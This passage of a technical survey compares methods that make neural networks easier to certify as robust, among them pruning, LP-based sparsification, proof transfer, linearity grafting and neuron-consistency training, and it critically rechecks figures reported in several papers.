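| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| Kaulen's network in the 2026 competition | 83.54% | 66.04% |

The best dense network is 12 points ahead of the best pruned one in verified accuracy and almost 20 points ahead in standard accuracy. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pruning, because Li and colleagues attribute their low figures to a small network and the later studies allowed 1,000 seconds per image. Differences of a point or less at the bottom of the table mean little. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points between seeds, and when Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher, its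 verified accuracy was 59.80% instead of 64.60%.

Progress has been much slower at a radius of 8/255. AD-CERT reached 35.84%, and well-tuned training on interval bounds alone, the oldest of these methods, reached 35.35%. The pruned network reached 31.5%, so it trails the best results by less at this radius than at the smaller one.

Melis and colleagues varied alpha on TinyImageNet and found a pattern that resembles the effect of pruning. As alpha fell, standard accuracy rose. Verified accuracy also rose at first, but below a certain alpha the network quickly became impossible to certify. This supports the view that training on interval bounds alone restricts a network more than necessary.

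Some of these methods still use sparsity penalties. Kaulen and colleagues included an L1 penalty in their search because it had helped certified training before, and Melis and colleagues used one with the same strength as De Palma's. It is unclear how much the penalty contributes, because the search varied it together with many other settings. Testing whether pruning still helps would require repeating the rounds of pruning with one of the newer methods.

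### A theorem about pruned policies

In the experiments above, pruning usually made networks easier to certify, but without any guarantee. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy chooses actions and learns from rewards. An attacker can change the policy's observations by at most epsilon, but not the real state of the world. The policy's value is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The theorem concerns the robustness gap, which is the value lost to the best possible attacker.

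It assumes a feed-forward network whose activation functions have limited slope, as ReLU does. The policy must either choose among a fixed set of actions with softmax probabilities or add random noise of constant size to a computed action. Rewards must be bounded. Under these conditions, the gap in any state is at most

alpha·c·L·epsilon,

where alpha depends on the size of the rewards and on how quickly they lose weight over time, and c depends on the noise. L is a limit on how strongly the network's output can react to its input. For ReLU networks, it is the product over all layers of the smaller of two numbers:

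- the square root of the sum of the squared weights
- the square root of (largest column sum × largest row sum), with both sums taken over absolute weights.

Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either number, so it cannot increase L or the bound. This holds for any choice of weights to delete, as long as the others stay fixed.

L does not depend on where the neurons' intervals are, so the counterexample to Lastruccio and colleagues' similar claim does not apply here. For the same reason, L can be very far from the network's actual behaviour.

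The paper's title is a stronger claim than its theorem. Suppose a network has one input s and two hidden ReLU neurons that both compute max(s, 0), with output weights of 1 and −1. The two neurons cancel, so the output is always 0 and no attacker can change it. The bound L is √2 × √2 = 2. Deleting the weight of −1 lowers L to √2 × 1, or about 1.41, but makes the network less robust, because the output is now max(s, 0) and an attacker can change it.

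In the experiments, the bound is also too loose to be informative. With the settings Pedley and colleagues used, alpha·c is about 79,000 times the largest possible reward per step, while no attacker could make the policy lose more than 200 times that reward. For one of the simulated robots, epsilon was 0.075, so the bound would be informative only if L were below about 0.034. A policy with an L that small would hardly react to its observations. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and derive a tighter local one, but pruning can make the local bound looser.

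### How a tighter bound can go with worse performance

Deleting every weight reduces L to zero. The policy then takes the same action whatever it observes, apart from noise, so changing its observations has no effect and the robustness gap is zero. But a walking robot with this policy falls over. The gap measures only the reward lost to an attack, so a policy that earns almost no reward can have a very small gap.

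Pedley and colleagues express this as a limit on how far a pruned policy under attack falls short of some reference policy. The shortfall is at most the sum of three terms:

1. the unpruned policy's shortfall without an attack
2. alpha·c·S·‖D‖, where ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared deleted weights and S measures how sensitive the policy is to changes in its weights
3. alpha·c·L·epsilon, with L computed after pruning.

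Pruning can only shrink the third term, but the second term usually grows as more weights are deleted. The sum may therefore fall at moderate sparsity and rise again at higher sparsity. One reason to prefer magnitude pruning is that it keeps ‖D‖ as small as possible for a given number of deletions.

### Hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d

The experiments use three simulated robots, the one-legged hopper and the two-legged halfcheetah and walker2d. Pedley and colleagues began pruning after the first quarter of training and raised the sparsity gradually while training continued. The theorem does not cover this schedule, because the remaining weights can grow between deletions. Small deletions every 10 to 20 updates gave steadier results than deletions at every update.

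The experiments measured rewards under four attacks but did not compute the certified bound for the trained policies, so the results show resistance to those attacks, not proved robustness. On hopper, robustness rose until pruning had removed about 40% of the weights. Halfcheetah kept its normal performance up to about 70%, while walker2d's robustness collapsed beyond 50%. Hopper improved most against attacks that change the policy's actions as much as possible or use a learned estimate of how good each action is, and improved less, and less consistently, against an attack that steers the policy towards observations with a low estimated value.

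The paper also reports a "sweet spot" for each pruning method, the sparsity with the best average of normal and attacked performance. In the table, a reward of 1 matches that of the unpruned policy, which was also trained to resist attacks. The figures are averages over five seeds.

| Robot | Deletion rule | Weights deleted | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
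| Hopper | Smallest | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Halfcheetah | Smallest | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Halfcheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Walker2d | Smallest | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 |

These figures do not match the paper's text. The text says that magnitude pruning consistently finds sweet spots at 30–50% for hopper and walker2d and 50–70% for halfcheetah. In the table, only hopper's sweet spot under magnitude pruning is in the stated range. Walker2d's is at 70%, where the text says its robustness had collapsed. Random deletion, which the text calls the least reliable method, had the highest average reward under attack on all three robots.

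In Walker2d, reward also rose by a third without any attack, so pruning may have improved the policy in general. Hopper is better evidence that pruning affects robustness, because reward there rose only under attack.

In 7 of 12 combinations of robot and pruning method, the worst pruned seed earned less reward under attack than the unpruned baseline, which counts against Pedley and colleagues' claim that the gains do not depend on lucky seeds. For walker2d with magnitude pruning, the worst seed earned 53% as much as the baseline. The paper does not make clear whether the baseline is an average over seeds. If it is, the worst seed would normally fall somewhat below it, but a drop of almost half is hard to reconcile with a claim that pruning cannot hurt.

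## Making an already trained network sparse in order to verify it

Repeated pruning can take thousands of epochs of retraining, which is impractical for someone with a finished network and only a few hundred labelled examples. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, modify such a network without retraining it. They solve a series of linear programs to find smaller weights that preserve the network's behaviour on a set of validation inputs. The method minimises an L1 norm, as a sparsity penalty does, but it is applied after training, like pruning.

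### The linear program for one layer

Each program rewrites one layer. Let x be the values that enter the layer for one validation input, and let W' and b' be the layer's new weights and biases, which are the unknowns. The program minimises

‖W'‖₁ + ‖b'‖₁,

the sum of the absolute values of all the new weights and biases, under four conditions that must hold for every validation input:

1. A neuron that was on stays on, so its entry in W'x + b' is at least 0. A neuron that was off stays off, so its entry is at most 0.
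2. Each neuron's output stays within a tolerance t of its old output.
3. The neurons in later layers, which keep their old weights for now, also stay on or off as before.
4. The correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least a margin M.

Baninajjar and colleagues fix the inputs and search over weights, the reverse of what a verifier does. Their optimization program doesn't allow any ReLU to switch between active and inactive, so all its constraints are linear and it needs no integer variables. After solving for the first hidden layer, they freeze it and move on to the next.

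An ordinary L1 penalty allows a worse fit in return for smaller weights, but the program's conditions must always hold. Unlike gradient descent, the solver can also return weights that are exactly zero.

### One neuron, three validation inputs

Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a bias of −0.2. The tolerance is zero, and there are three validation inputs. The neuron is on for the first two and off for the third, so the new weights must satisfy

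- w1 + 0.5·w2 + b = 0.45
- w2 + w3 + b = 0.3
- 0.25·w2 + 0.25·w3 + b ≤ 0.

| | Original neuron | Rewritten neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.35, 0.4, 0 |
| Bias | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sum the program minimises | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Value at (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value at (0, 1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value at (0, 0.25, 0.25) | −0.075 | 0 |

The second and third weights are interchangeable in the last two conditions, but the second also helps to meet the first condition. The solution with the lowest penalty therefore moves the third weight's contribution to the second and sets the third to zero. Magnitude pruning would have deleted the same weight without adjusting the others, which would have changed the neuron's values.

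The sum of absolute weights falls from 1 to 0.75, so the neuron's interval is a quarter narrower around any input. However, the neuron becomes unstable around the third input. If each coordinate of that input can change by up to 0.05, the original interval is [−0.125, −0.025], which is entirely negative, and the new one is [−0.0375, 0.0375], which contains zero. This can happen because the program makes weights small but does not directly reward stability. It requires an off neuron to stay at or below zero, but not well below.

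With a tolerance of zero, we can also estimate how sparse the first layer must become. Each first-layer neuron in an MNIST network has 784 weights and a bias, and 200 validation images impose 200 conditions on them. A solvable linear program always has an optimal solution with no more nonzero unknowns than conditions, so at least 585 of the 785 values can be zero. In a later layer with only 50 inputs, the same 200 images may almost completely determine each neuron's weights and bias.

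Some of the zeros probably don't reduce accuracy. A pixel that is black in all 200 images appears in no condition, so its weight becomes zero. Ordinary training barely changes the weights of pixels that are always black, so they can keep their random starting values. These weights don't affect accuracy on normal images, but they widen every first-layer interval because an attacker may brighten those pixels.

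### What the hard guarantees cover

The "hard robustness guarantees" in the study's full title are conditions that the solver may not violate, but they apply only at the validation inputs. A margin of M at one image does not by itself prove anything about a slightly different image, so proving robustness still requires running a verifier on the rewritten network.

The margin also can't explain the main MNIST results, because those networks had a tolerance of zero. Their outputs on the validation images are the same as before, so the score differences on those images can't have grown, and the gains must come from the new weights.

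### Results on MNIST

Baninajjar and colleagues used the first 400 MNIST test images, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The networks are fully connected, and "5 × 100" means five hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The table shows how many of the 200 test images were proved robust by ERAN, used here as an incomplete verifier, before and after the rewriting.

| Network | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 0.02 | Epsilon 0.03 |
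|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 181 → 185 | 137 → 171 | 45 → 151 |
| 2 × 100 | 170 → 185 | 67 → 170 | 7 → 140 |
| 5 × 100 | 151 → 184 | 27 → 149 | 1 → 76 |
| 5 × 200 | 54 → 168 | 1 → 59 | 0 → 9 |
| 8 × 100 | 134 → 170 | 35 → 121 | 1 → 56 |
| 8 × 200 | 45 → 160 | 1 → 44 | 0 → 6 |

The study's headline figure of 76 times more verified samples comes from the 5 × 100 network at an epsilon of 0.03, where the number of images ERAN verified rose from 1 to 76. Had ERAN verified two images on the original network instead of one, the ratio would have been 38. On the 2 × 100 network at the same epsilon, the number rose by 133, a larger gain, but the ratio was only 20. At an epsilon of 0.05, ERAN verified 64 images on the rewritten 2 × 50 network but no more than 7 on any network with five or eight hidden layers.

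Baninajjar and colleagues report accuracy mostly in graphs and describe it as within the same range as before. SafeDeep, a slower verifier that refines its bounds step by step, verified at least 180 of the 200 images on every rewritten network at 0.01, so each network classified at least 90% of the images correctly. A larger tolerance gives the solver more freedom but can reduce accuracy. For a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, accuracy stayed above 90% when each neuron's output could change by up to 10%, and fell to about 80% when it could change by up to 30%.

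SafeDeep's average time per image at 0.01 fell from 240 to 94 seconds on the 8 × 200 network and from 106 to 35 seconds on the 5 × 200 network. ERAN's time on the 8 × 200 network fell less, from 16 to 11 seconds. Rewriting the 8 × 200 network took 618 seconds, which the faster verification makes up for after five images with SafeDeep and about 124 with ERAN.

A complete verifier is needed to tell whether the rewritten networks are more robust or only easier to verify. Baninajjar and colleagues ran Marabou on the 2 × 50 network with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Each of the 200 images required nine queries, one for each wrong class.

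| Original network | Rewritten: proved | Rewritten: refuted | Rewritten: timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved (41) | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuted (805) | 269 | 275 | 261 |
| Timeout (954) | 927 | 0 | 27 |

Timeouts fell from 954 to 288, so the rewritten network is easier to verify. It is also more robust, because Marabou proved 269 properties that were false for the original network and found no true property that became false. These numbers count individual queries, and an image is robust only if all nine of its queries hold. For the larger networks, more than 75% of the queries timed out.

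### Against magnitude pruning and a sparse training method

Baninajjar and colleagues compared their method with magnitude pruning and with sparse-optimization pruning, a 2018 method by Manngård, Kronqvist and Böling. Despite its name, sparse-optimization pruning enforces sparsity during training. It turns a constrained problem into a loss with extra terms, much like a sparsity penalty. Baninajjar and colleagues object that the result may violate the original constraints.

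On MNIST, ERAN and SafeDeep verified up to 46 times more images on the rewritten networks than after magnitude pruning, and up to 51 times more than after sparse-optimization pruning, at similar accuracy. The study doesn't report the counts, but it used only 200 test images, so a ratio of 46 means that the tool verified at most 4 images on the pruned network, and a ratio of 51 means at most 3. The two maxima may come from different networks and radii, so they don't show which of the older methods did better.

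In another test, nine networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, pruned by 10% to 90%, were no easier to verify than the dense network they came from. These networks had been robustly trained, so pruning may have helped them less than it would help ordinary ones. The result is still consistent with Guidotti and colleagues' earlier finding that deleting scattered small weights often helps verification less than shrinking weights or removing neurons.

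### Seizures and arrhythmias

The other two datasets are medical, and each patient has a separate small convolutional network. For 23 patients with epilepsy, the networks detect seizures in brain recordings. These networks have two convolutional layers, with 3 and 5 filters, and a layer of 40 neurons. For 14 heart patients, the networks detect arrhythmias and have one convolutional layer with 3 filters and a layer of 40 neurons.

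| | Seizures | Arrhythmias |
|---|---|---|
| Average validation or test set per patient | about 50 samples | about 120 samples |
| Accuracy, original | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy, magnitude pruning | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| Accuracy, rewritten | 82.5% | 92.0% |
| Most verified against original, ERAN | 9 times | 34 times |
| Most verified against original, SafeDeep | 24 times | 30 times |
| Most verified against magnitude pruning | 19 times | 27 times |

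These ratios also come without counts. The verified share of a rewritten network cannot exceed its accuracy, so if the ratios compare averages over patients, they limit how large the baselines were. The ratio of 24 on the seizure data then means that SafeDeep verified at most 3.4% of samples on the original networks, fewer than two of a typical patient's 50. The ratio of 34 on the arrhythmia data means at most 2.7%, or about three samples of 120. The smallest seizure dataset has 44 samples, about nine of them for validation and nine for testing.

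Magnitude pruning set every value below a tenth of the largest one to zero, which removed 40–50% of the weights in the seizure networks. The rewritten networks were about 40% sparser. When Baninajjar and colleagues pruned by magnitude to a similar sparsity, accuracy fell to 68.4%, compared with 82.5% for the rewritten networks. The linear program thus chooses and adjusts weights far better than a simple cut-off. But Baninajjar and colleagues mention no fine-tuning after the cut-off, and the program used the validation data. A fairer comparison would have used a pruned network fine-tuned on the same data.

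### Searching a pruned copy for counterexamples

A proof about a sparsified network does not apply to the original. In each of the 269 queries above, the property is proved for the sparse network, but the original has a counterexample. Pham and colleagues keep the dense network and use a pruned copy only to search for counterexamples in the dense one.

Gurobi searches for an input that makes the copy score a chosen wrong class as far above the correct class as possible. Each time Gurobi finds a candidate, the algorithm runs it through the dense network. If the dense network scores the wrong class higher, the candidate is a genuine counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise, Gurobi continues searching.

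This check works because a counterexample is a single input, which can be tested with one pass through the dense network. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, so it can't be checked this way. Even if Gurobi proved that the copy had no counterexample, the dense network might still have one, because the deleted weights contribute to its scores and could change its answer. A failed search therefore gives no information about the dense network.

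The dense networks had two or four layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Each query allowed a total change of about 5 across all pixels and had a 300-second limit. The table shows how often searching the copy was faster than searching the dense network, not counting fine-tuning time.

| What was deleted | Fine-tuned | 30% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | 67.5% | 71.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% | 83.8% |
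| Weights | Yes | 65.6% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| Neurons | No | 75.0% | 78.8% | 70.6% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Neurons | Yes | 59.4% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 46.3% |

Fine-tuning helped a little after heavy weight pruning, but searching the dense network directly was generally faster once the time spent fine-tuning was counted. After neuron pruning, fine-tuning made results worse. Pham and colleagues suggest that it makes the pruned copy too different from the original, so fewer counterexamples work on both. Higher pruning rates made successful searches much faster but also led to more timeouts.

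Without fine-tuning, some pruned copies were almost as inaccurate as random guessing but still helped the search. For example, a copy could be identical to the dense network except that its score for the digit 3 is always 100 too high. It would call every image a 3 and be right about 10% of the time. But adding a constant to a score does not change which input maximises the difference between two scores, so the search would lead to the same input as on the dense network. Pruning does more than shift scores by a constant, but a copy that keeps the largest weights may still respond to changes in the pixels much as the original does, even when its predictions are wrong.

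### When a proof does carry over

A proof about the copy can be extended to the dense network if one also proves something about how the two differ. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, give such a condition. For an input x, let m_dense(x) be the dense network's correct-class score minus a wrong class's score, and let m_copy(x) be the same difference for the copy. If the minimum of

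m_dense(x) − m_copy(x)

over the region is at least zero for every wrong class, then the dense network is right wherever the copy is. A robustness proof for the copy then also covers the dense network.

The method bounds this minimum by putting both networks into one linear program with a shared input and relaxing the ReLUs. Sharing the input makes the bounds much tighter. For pruned MNIST networks at an epsilon of 0.01, the range computed for the difference had an average width of 1.6, compared with 10.0 from bounding each network separately and combining the results.

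The networks were the seven-layer ones from the pruning test above. At an epsilon of 0.001, the share of images for which a correct pruned copy implied a correct dense network rose with the pruning rate. Heavily pruned copies are less similar to the original, but the condition requires only that the dense network have a larger margin than the copy, and its margins tended to be larger. The computed minimum of the difference averaged 1.9 at an epsilon of 0.001 and 1.1 at 0.01. Baninajjar and colleagues also suggest that sparser copies may be easier for the method to analyse.

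The paper could establish almost no implications in either direction on MNIST for networks rewritten by its own linear program. The average minimum was −0.2 at 0.001 and −2.1 at 0.01. So this condition rarely allows a proof to be transferred from a verification-friendly network back to the network it came from.

This approach also saves little computation, because the joint program contains both the dense network and the copy, making it larger than a program for the dense network alone. Solving it took about 15 seconds per MNIST image at a tenth of the smallest radius in the ERAN results above. The condition is more useful for checking that a compact network on a medical device is right whenever the original is, which requires the implication in the opposite direction. That direction was harder to establish for pruned networks on both medical datasets.

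### Reusing parts of a proof

Someone who has already verified the dense network may want to verify a pruned version without starting again. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, do this with templates. A template is a box of values at some middle layer from which the rest of the network provably reaches the right class. Their tool, FANC, works in four steps:

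1. It builds a few templates for an image on the dense network.
2. It passes the image through the pruned network and widens each template around the resulting values.
3. It checks each widened template again by running the verifier through the later layers of the pruned network, and discards those that fail.
4. For each query, it computes bounds only up to the template's layer. If they fit inside a valid template, the property holds. If not, it continues to the output as usual.

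The third step makes the method sound, because the old proof supplies only a promising guess, which FANC must prove again for the new weights. FANC saves time by using one template for many queries. In the pruning experiments, an attacker could change any 2 × 2 patch of pixels arbitrarily, which gives 729 queries for one MNIST image.

The table shows how much faster the queries ran with templates than without, excluding the time to build the templates. Ugare and colleagues pruned only the fully connected layers of the convolutional networks.

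| Network | 0% deleted | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.80× | 2.77× | 1.09× | 0.99× |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.50× | 1.51× | 1.48× | 0.97× |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 1.87× | 1.55× | 1.40× | 1.16× |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1.41× | 1.44× | 1.41× | 1.31× |

On the fully connected MNIST network, almost all the benefit of the templates disappeared between 60% and 70% sparsity. Over that range, the largest relative difference between the dense and pruned networks' layer values rose from 0.10 to 0.16. A template from the dense network is useful only while the pruned network still behaves much like it. Templates made verifying each network together with its nine pruned versions 1.36 to 1.73 times faster, including the time to build them.

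Without templates, deleting 90% of the weights cut verification time from 31.7 to 27.4 seconds on the fully connected MNIST network and from 81.0 to 49.0 seconds on the CIFAR-10 one. On MNIST, reusing templates saved far more time than pruning did.

When every pixel may change by up to epsilon, Ugare and colleagues found no overall speedup, because there are too few queries per image for the templates to save more time than they take. They tested only robustly trained networks, because their verifier usually failed on other networks even before pruning. They describe one earlier method that works from a simplified network back to the original, which is the direction a user of sparse copies would want. It merges similar neurons instead of deleting weights, and was 1.25 times faster on fully connected networks.

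Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when templates work. They reused proofs between queries on the same network and did not test pruned versions, but the constraint they identified applies to pruned versions too. A template that covers several queries must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any of them. If different queries make different neurons unstable, the template has too many unstable neurons for the verifier to prove anything from it.

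Even a good template lets the verifier skip only the layers after it. If a template after the second of seven layers matches 60% of the queries, the verifier skips 0.6 × 5/7, or 43%, of the work, so the speedup is at most 1.75. The time spent building and checking templates reduces the speedup further. Placing templates at fixed layers, as earlier work did, made verification 1–14% slower on networks where few queries matched. FastCert, the tool that Das and colleagues propose, first samples 200 queries and then uses templates only where they are likely to save time. It was on average 1.13 times faster than placing templates at fixed layers.

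Matches were generally more common on networks from certified training than from ordinary or adversarial training. No queries matched on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. Pruning that leaves more neurons stable might therefore make templates more useful within the pruned network but make templates from the dense network fit less well. Researchers could test this by computing Das and colleagues' measure, the share of neurons that are stable across most queries, for a dense network and its pruned versions together.

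## Making neurons linear without removing weights

The methods so far make networks easier to verify by removing or shrinking weights, but neither is strictly necessary. The three-weight neuron in the first worked example had the interval [−0.002, 0.208], and deleting its smallest weight made it stable. Raising its bias by 0.002 also makes it stable and keeps all three weights. Verification may therefore require linear neurons rather than zero weights. Two methods target linearity directly, one after training and one during it.

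### Linearity grafting

Chen and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and make some of its neurons linear:

1. They rank the neurons by instability, which is the number of images around which a neuron is unstable.
2. They rank them again by importance, using the size of the gradient at each neuron's output.
3. They scale both rankings to run from 0 to 1 and select the neurons with the largest values of gamma·(instability) − (importance). Gamma falls from 2 to 0 as the selection grows, so instability counts most at first.
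4. They replace each selected neuron's ReLU with a·z + b, where a and b are trainable and differ between neurons.
5. They fine-tune the whole network for 100 epochs.

A grafted neuron is linear, so it needs no integer variable and its relaxation is exact. With a = 0 and b = 0, it always outputs zero, which is the same as pruning it. With a = 1 and b = 0, it behaves like a ReLU that is always on. Xiao and colleagues had already used these two fixed replacements for ReLUs that rarely switch. With grafting, training can also produce linear functions between these two.

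Chen and colleagues conclude that sparsity is a special case of linearity, which is true of pruned neurons but not of pruned weights. A neuron that has lost 90% of its incoming weights still has its ReLU, so it can still be unstable. A grafted neuron is linear even though it keeps all its weights.

### Before and after grafting

The table shows the effect of grafting half of the neurons. The radius is 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 elsewhere. α,β-CROWN checked 1,000 images per network, with a limit of 300 seconds each.

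| Network | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, MNIST | 31.3% → 5.9% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 0.1% → 82.3% | 262 s → 40 s |
| Seven layers, SVHN | 10.8% → 3.1% | 89.7% → 78.8% | 16.7% → 57.8% | 218 s → 17 s |
| Four layers, CIFAR-10 | 15.9% → 5.4% | 80.0% → 74.1% | 37.4% → 50.4% | 128 s → 39 s |
| Seven layers, CIFAR-10 | 17.8% → 4.3% | 84.9% → 62.2% | 1.3% → 39.1% | 122 s → 43 s |
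| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 19.9% → 6.0% | 76.7% → 60.1% | 0.8% → 38.1% | 46 s → 43 s |

On MNIST, grafting made a practically unverifiable network verifiable and lowered standard accuracy by only 0.6 points. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network lost 22.7 points of standard accuracy, and its accuracy under attack fell from 68.1% to 47.7%. Grafting probably made this network less robust but let the verifier prove much more of the robustness that remained, as happened when Li and colleagues pruned adversarially trained networks.

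The verification times are less informative than the verified accuracies. Grafting only 30% of the residual network's neurons raised the mean time from 46 to 154 seconds, although verified accuracy rose from 0.8% to 24.5%. Chen and colleagues explain that the original network's bounds were so loose that the verifier stopped early on some images without verifying them.

Grafting did less well at the larger radius of 8/255, tested only on the four-layer network. Verified accuracy rose from 0.3% to 4.7% with half the neurons grafted and to 14.9% with 80% grafted, while standard accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.9% and 46.8% respectively. Even the dense network that Li and colleagues produced by certified training reached 29.3% verified accuracy at this radius.

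### Grafted against pruned neurons

Grafting verified far more images than three existing methods of pruning neurons. On the seven-layer MNIST network, grafting verified 82.3% of images, compared with 12.7% for the best pruning method. But the pruning methods did not use instability to choose neurons, so they differed from grafting both in which neurons were chosen and in what replaced them. A further test on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network separates the effects of these two differences. In each case, half of the neurons were pruned or grafted.

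| Change | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 80.0% | 37.4% |
| Pruned, chosen by importance | 10.2% | 79.1% | 42.5% |
| Pruned, chosen by instability and importance | 5.6% | 73.2% | 48.4% |
| Grafted, chosen by instability and importance | 5.4% | 74.1% | 50.4% |

Pruning the neurons that grafting would have chosen gives 11 of the 13 points of verified accuracy. The trainable line adds the other 2 points, along with 0.9 points of standard accuracy, but these differences are small and come from a single training run. The gap may be small because most of the learned slopes are around 0.1 to 0.3, closer to the slope of a pruned neuron (0) than to that of one that is always on (1).

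The choice of neurons matters much more. When Chen and colleagues grafted half of the neurons in the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, choosing them by importance alone gave 2.1% verified accuracy and 82.4% standard accuracy. Choosing by instability alone gave 38.7% verified and 59.4% standard accuracy. Using both criteria gave 39.1% and 62.2%, so considering importance added almost 3 points of standard accuracy. Much of grafting's advantage over ordinary neuron pruning therefore comes from targeting unstable neurons, which a pruning method could also do.

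### The network with 17 million parameters

The largest network had 17.2 million parameters, and the verifier could not load it into 48 gigabytes of graphics memory before grafting. The paper's introduction reports a verified accuracy of 32.30% at 8/255 for this network, but its results table gives the same figure at 2/255. The table is more likely to be correct, because the only results at 8/255 are for the four-layer network.

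This figure also required grafting 80% of the neurons, which lowered standard accuracy from 90.68% to 40.80%. Only 0.17% of the neurons were still unstable, and verification took about four seconds per image. With half of the neurons grafted, verified accuracy was 28.30% and standard accuracy was 62.62%. This second network is better for most purposes, since its standard accuracy is about 22 points higher and its verified accuracy is only 4 points lower.

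### Choosing neurons by the error they cause

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, argue that grafting should target the neurons that loosen the bounds most. They score each neuron by multiplying the width of its interval by the size of its largest outgoing weight. They work backwards from the last hidden layer and count only the weights that lead to neurons already selected in the next layer.

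They also add a slope loss. The line that bounds an unstable ReLU from above has slope s = u/(u − l), and the loss pushes s away from 1/2 towards 0 or 1. If the interval has width w, then u = s·w and l = −(1 − s)·w, so the gap between the line and the ReLU is at most

s·(1 − s)·w.

The gap is largest at s = 1/2 and is zero at both ends. The three-weight neuron has the interval [−0.002, 0.208] and a gap of about 0.002. A neuron with the equally wide interval [−0.105, 0.105] has a gap of 0.0525, more than 26 times as large, although each counts as one unstable neuron.

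The table shows their results for the 17-million-parameter network at 2/255, including their own run of the earlier method.

| Method | Unstable neurons | Standard accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 17.3% | 89.6% | 0.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' selection | 9.2% | 78.7% | 9.4% |
| Han and Kim's selection | 8.8% | 79.6% | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues' selection, stability loss, L1 penalty, weight pruning | 8.4% | 75.5% | 25.5% |
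| Han and Kim's selection, slope loss, L1 penalty, weight pruning | 1.2% | 68.9% | 51.4% |

By coincidence, the new selection reached the same verified accuracy, 32.3%, as the network that Chen and colleagues had grafted at 80%, but with almost twice the standard accuracy. It left nearly as many unstable neurons as the older selection, but its verified accuracy was more than three times as high.

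The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On MNIST, the older selection with the stability loss reached 95.3%, while Han and Kim's selection with the slope loss reached 81.8%. Han and Kim also tried selecting the neurons with the lowest scores on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network. Verified accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 52.0% for the highest scores, a difference of three images. Most of the method's benefit on that network may therefore have come from its other parts.

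Replacing unstable ReLUs with lines of slope at most 1 can make a network more sensitive to its input, although Han and Kim state that it cannot. For example, a network that computes max(s, 0) − max(−s, 0) always outputs s, which changes at rate 1. Replacing both ReLUs with lines of slope 1 gives s − (−s) = 2s, which changes at rate 2. Han and Kim's statement can hold for an upper limit on sensitivity that ignores cancellation between neurons.

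### Training neurons to behave consistently

Grafting changes neurons after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues, who proposed neuron behaviour consistency, instead train ordinary ReLUs to stay on or stay off. Ideally, they would count the neurons that have the same sign on an image x and a nearby image x'. A count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so they compare whole layers. Let v and v' be a layer's pre-activations on the two images. The loss is

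(classification loss on x) − beta·C(x, x'),

where C adds up two kinds of terms:

- for each hidden layer, the cosine similarity v·v'/(‖v‖·‖v'‖), divided by 2^r, where r is 1 for the layer with the fewest neurons, 2 for the next, and so on
- minus the KL divergence between the class probabilities for x and x', a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

At every training step, an attack searches for the x' within the perturbation radius that minimizes C. This gives no guarantee, because a neuron may switch at a point the attack missed.

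Cosine similarity is also an imperfect substitute for counting signs. If a layer's values change from (3, 0.1) to (3, −0.1), one of its two neurons has switched, but the similarity is still 0.998. If they change from (1, 1) to (1, 0.1), neither has switched, but the similarity drops to 0.77. The loss therefore mainly keeps large values steady, which narrows their range but can let small values cross zero.

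Liu and colleagues trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and tested at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they trained at 8/255 and tested at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255. Their method did best at every radius on the smallest MNIST network. The next table covers M3, their largest MNIST network, which has about two million parameters. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked copy.

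| Training on M3 | Standard accuracy | Verified, 0.1 | Verified, 0.2 | Verified, 0.3 | Stable neurons, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.3% | 87.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 99.1% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Stability loss | 99.3% | 86.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Behaviour consistency | 99.0% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 0% | 52.5% |
| Stability loss, then both | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 38.9% | 53.8% |

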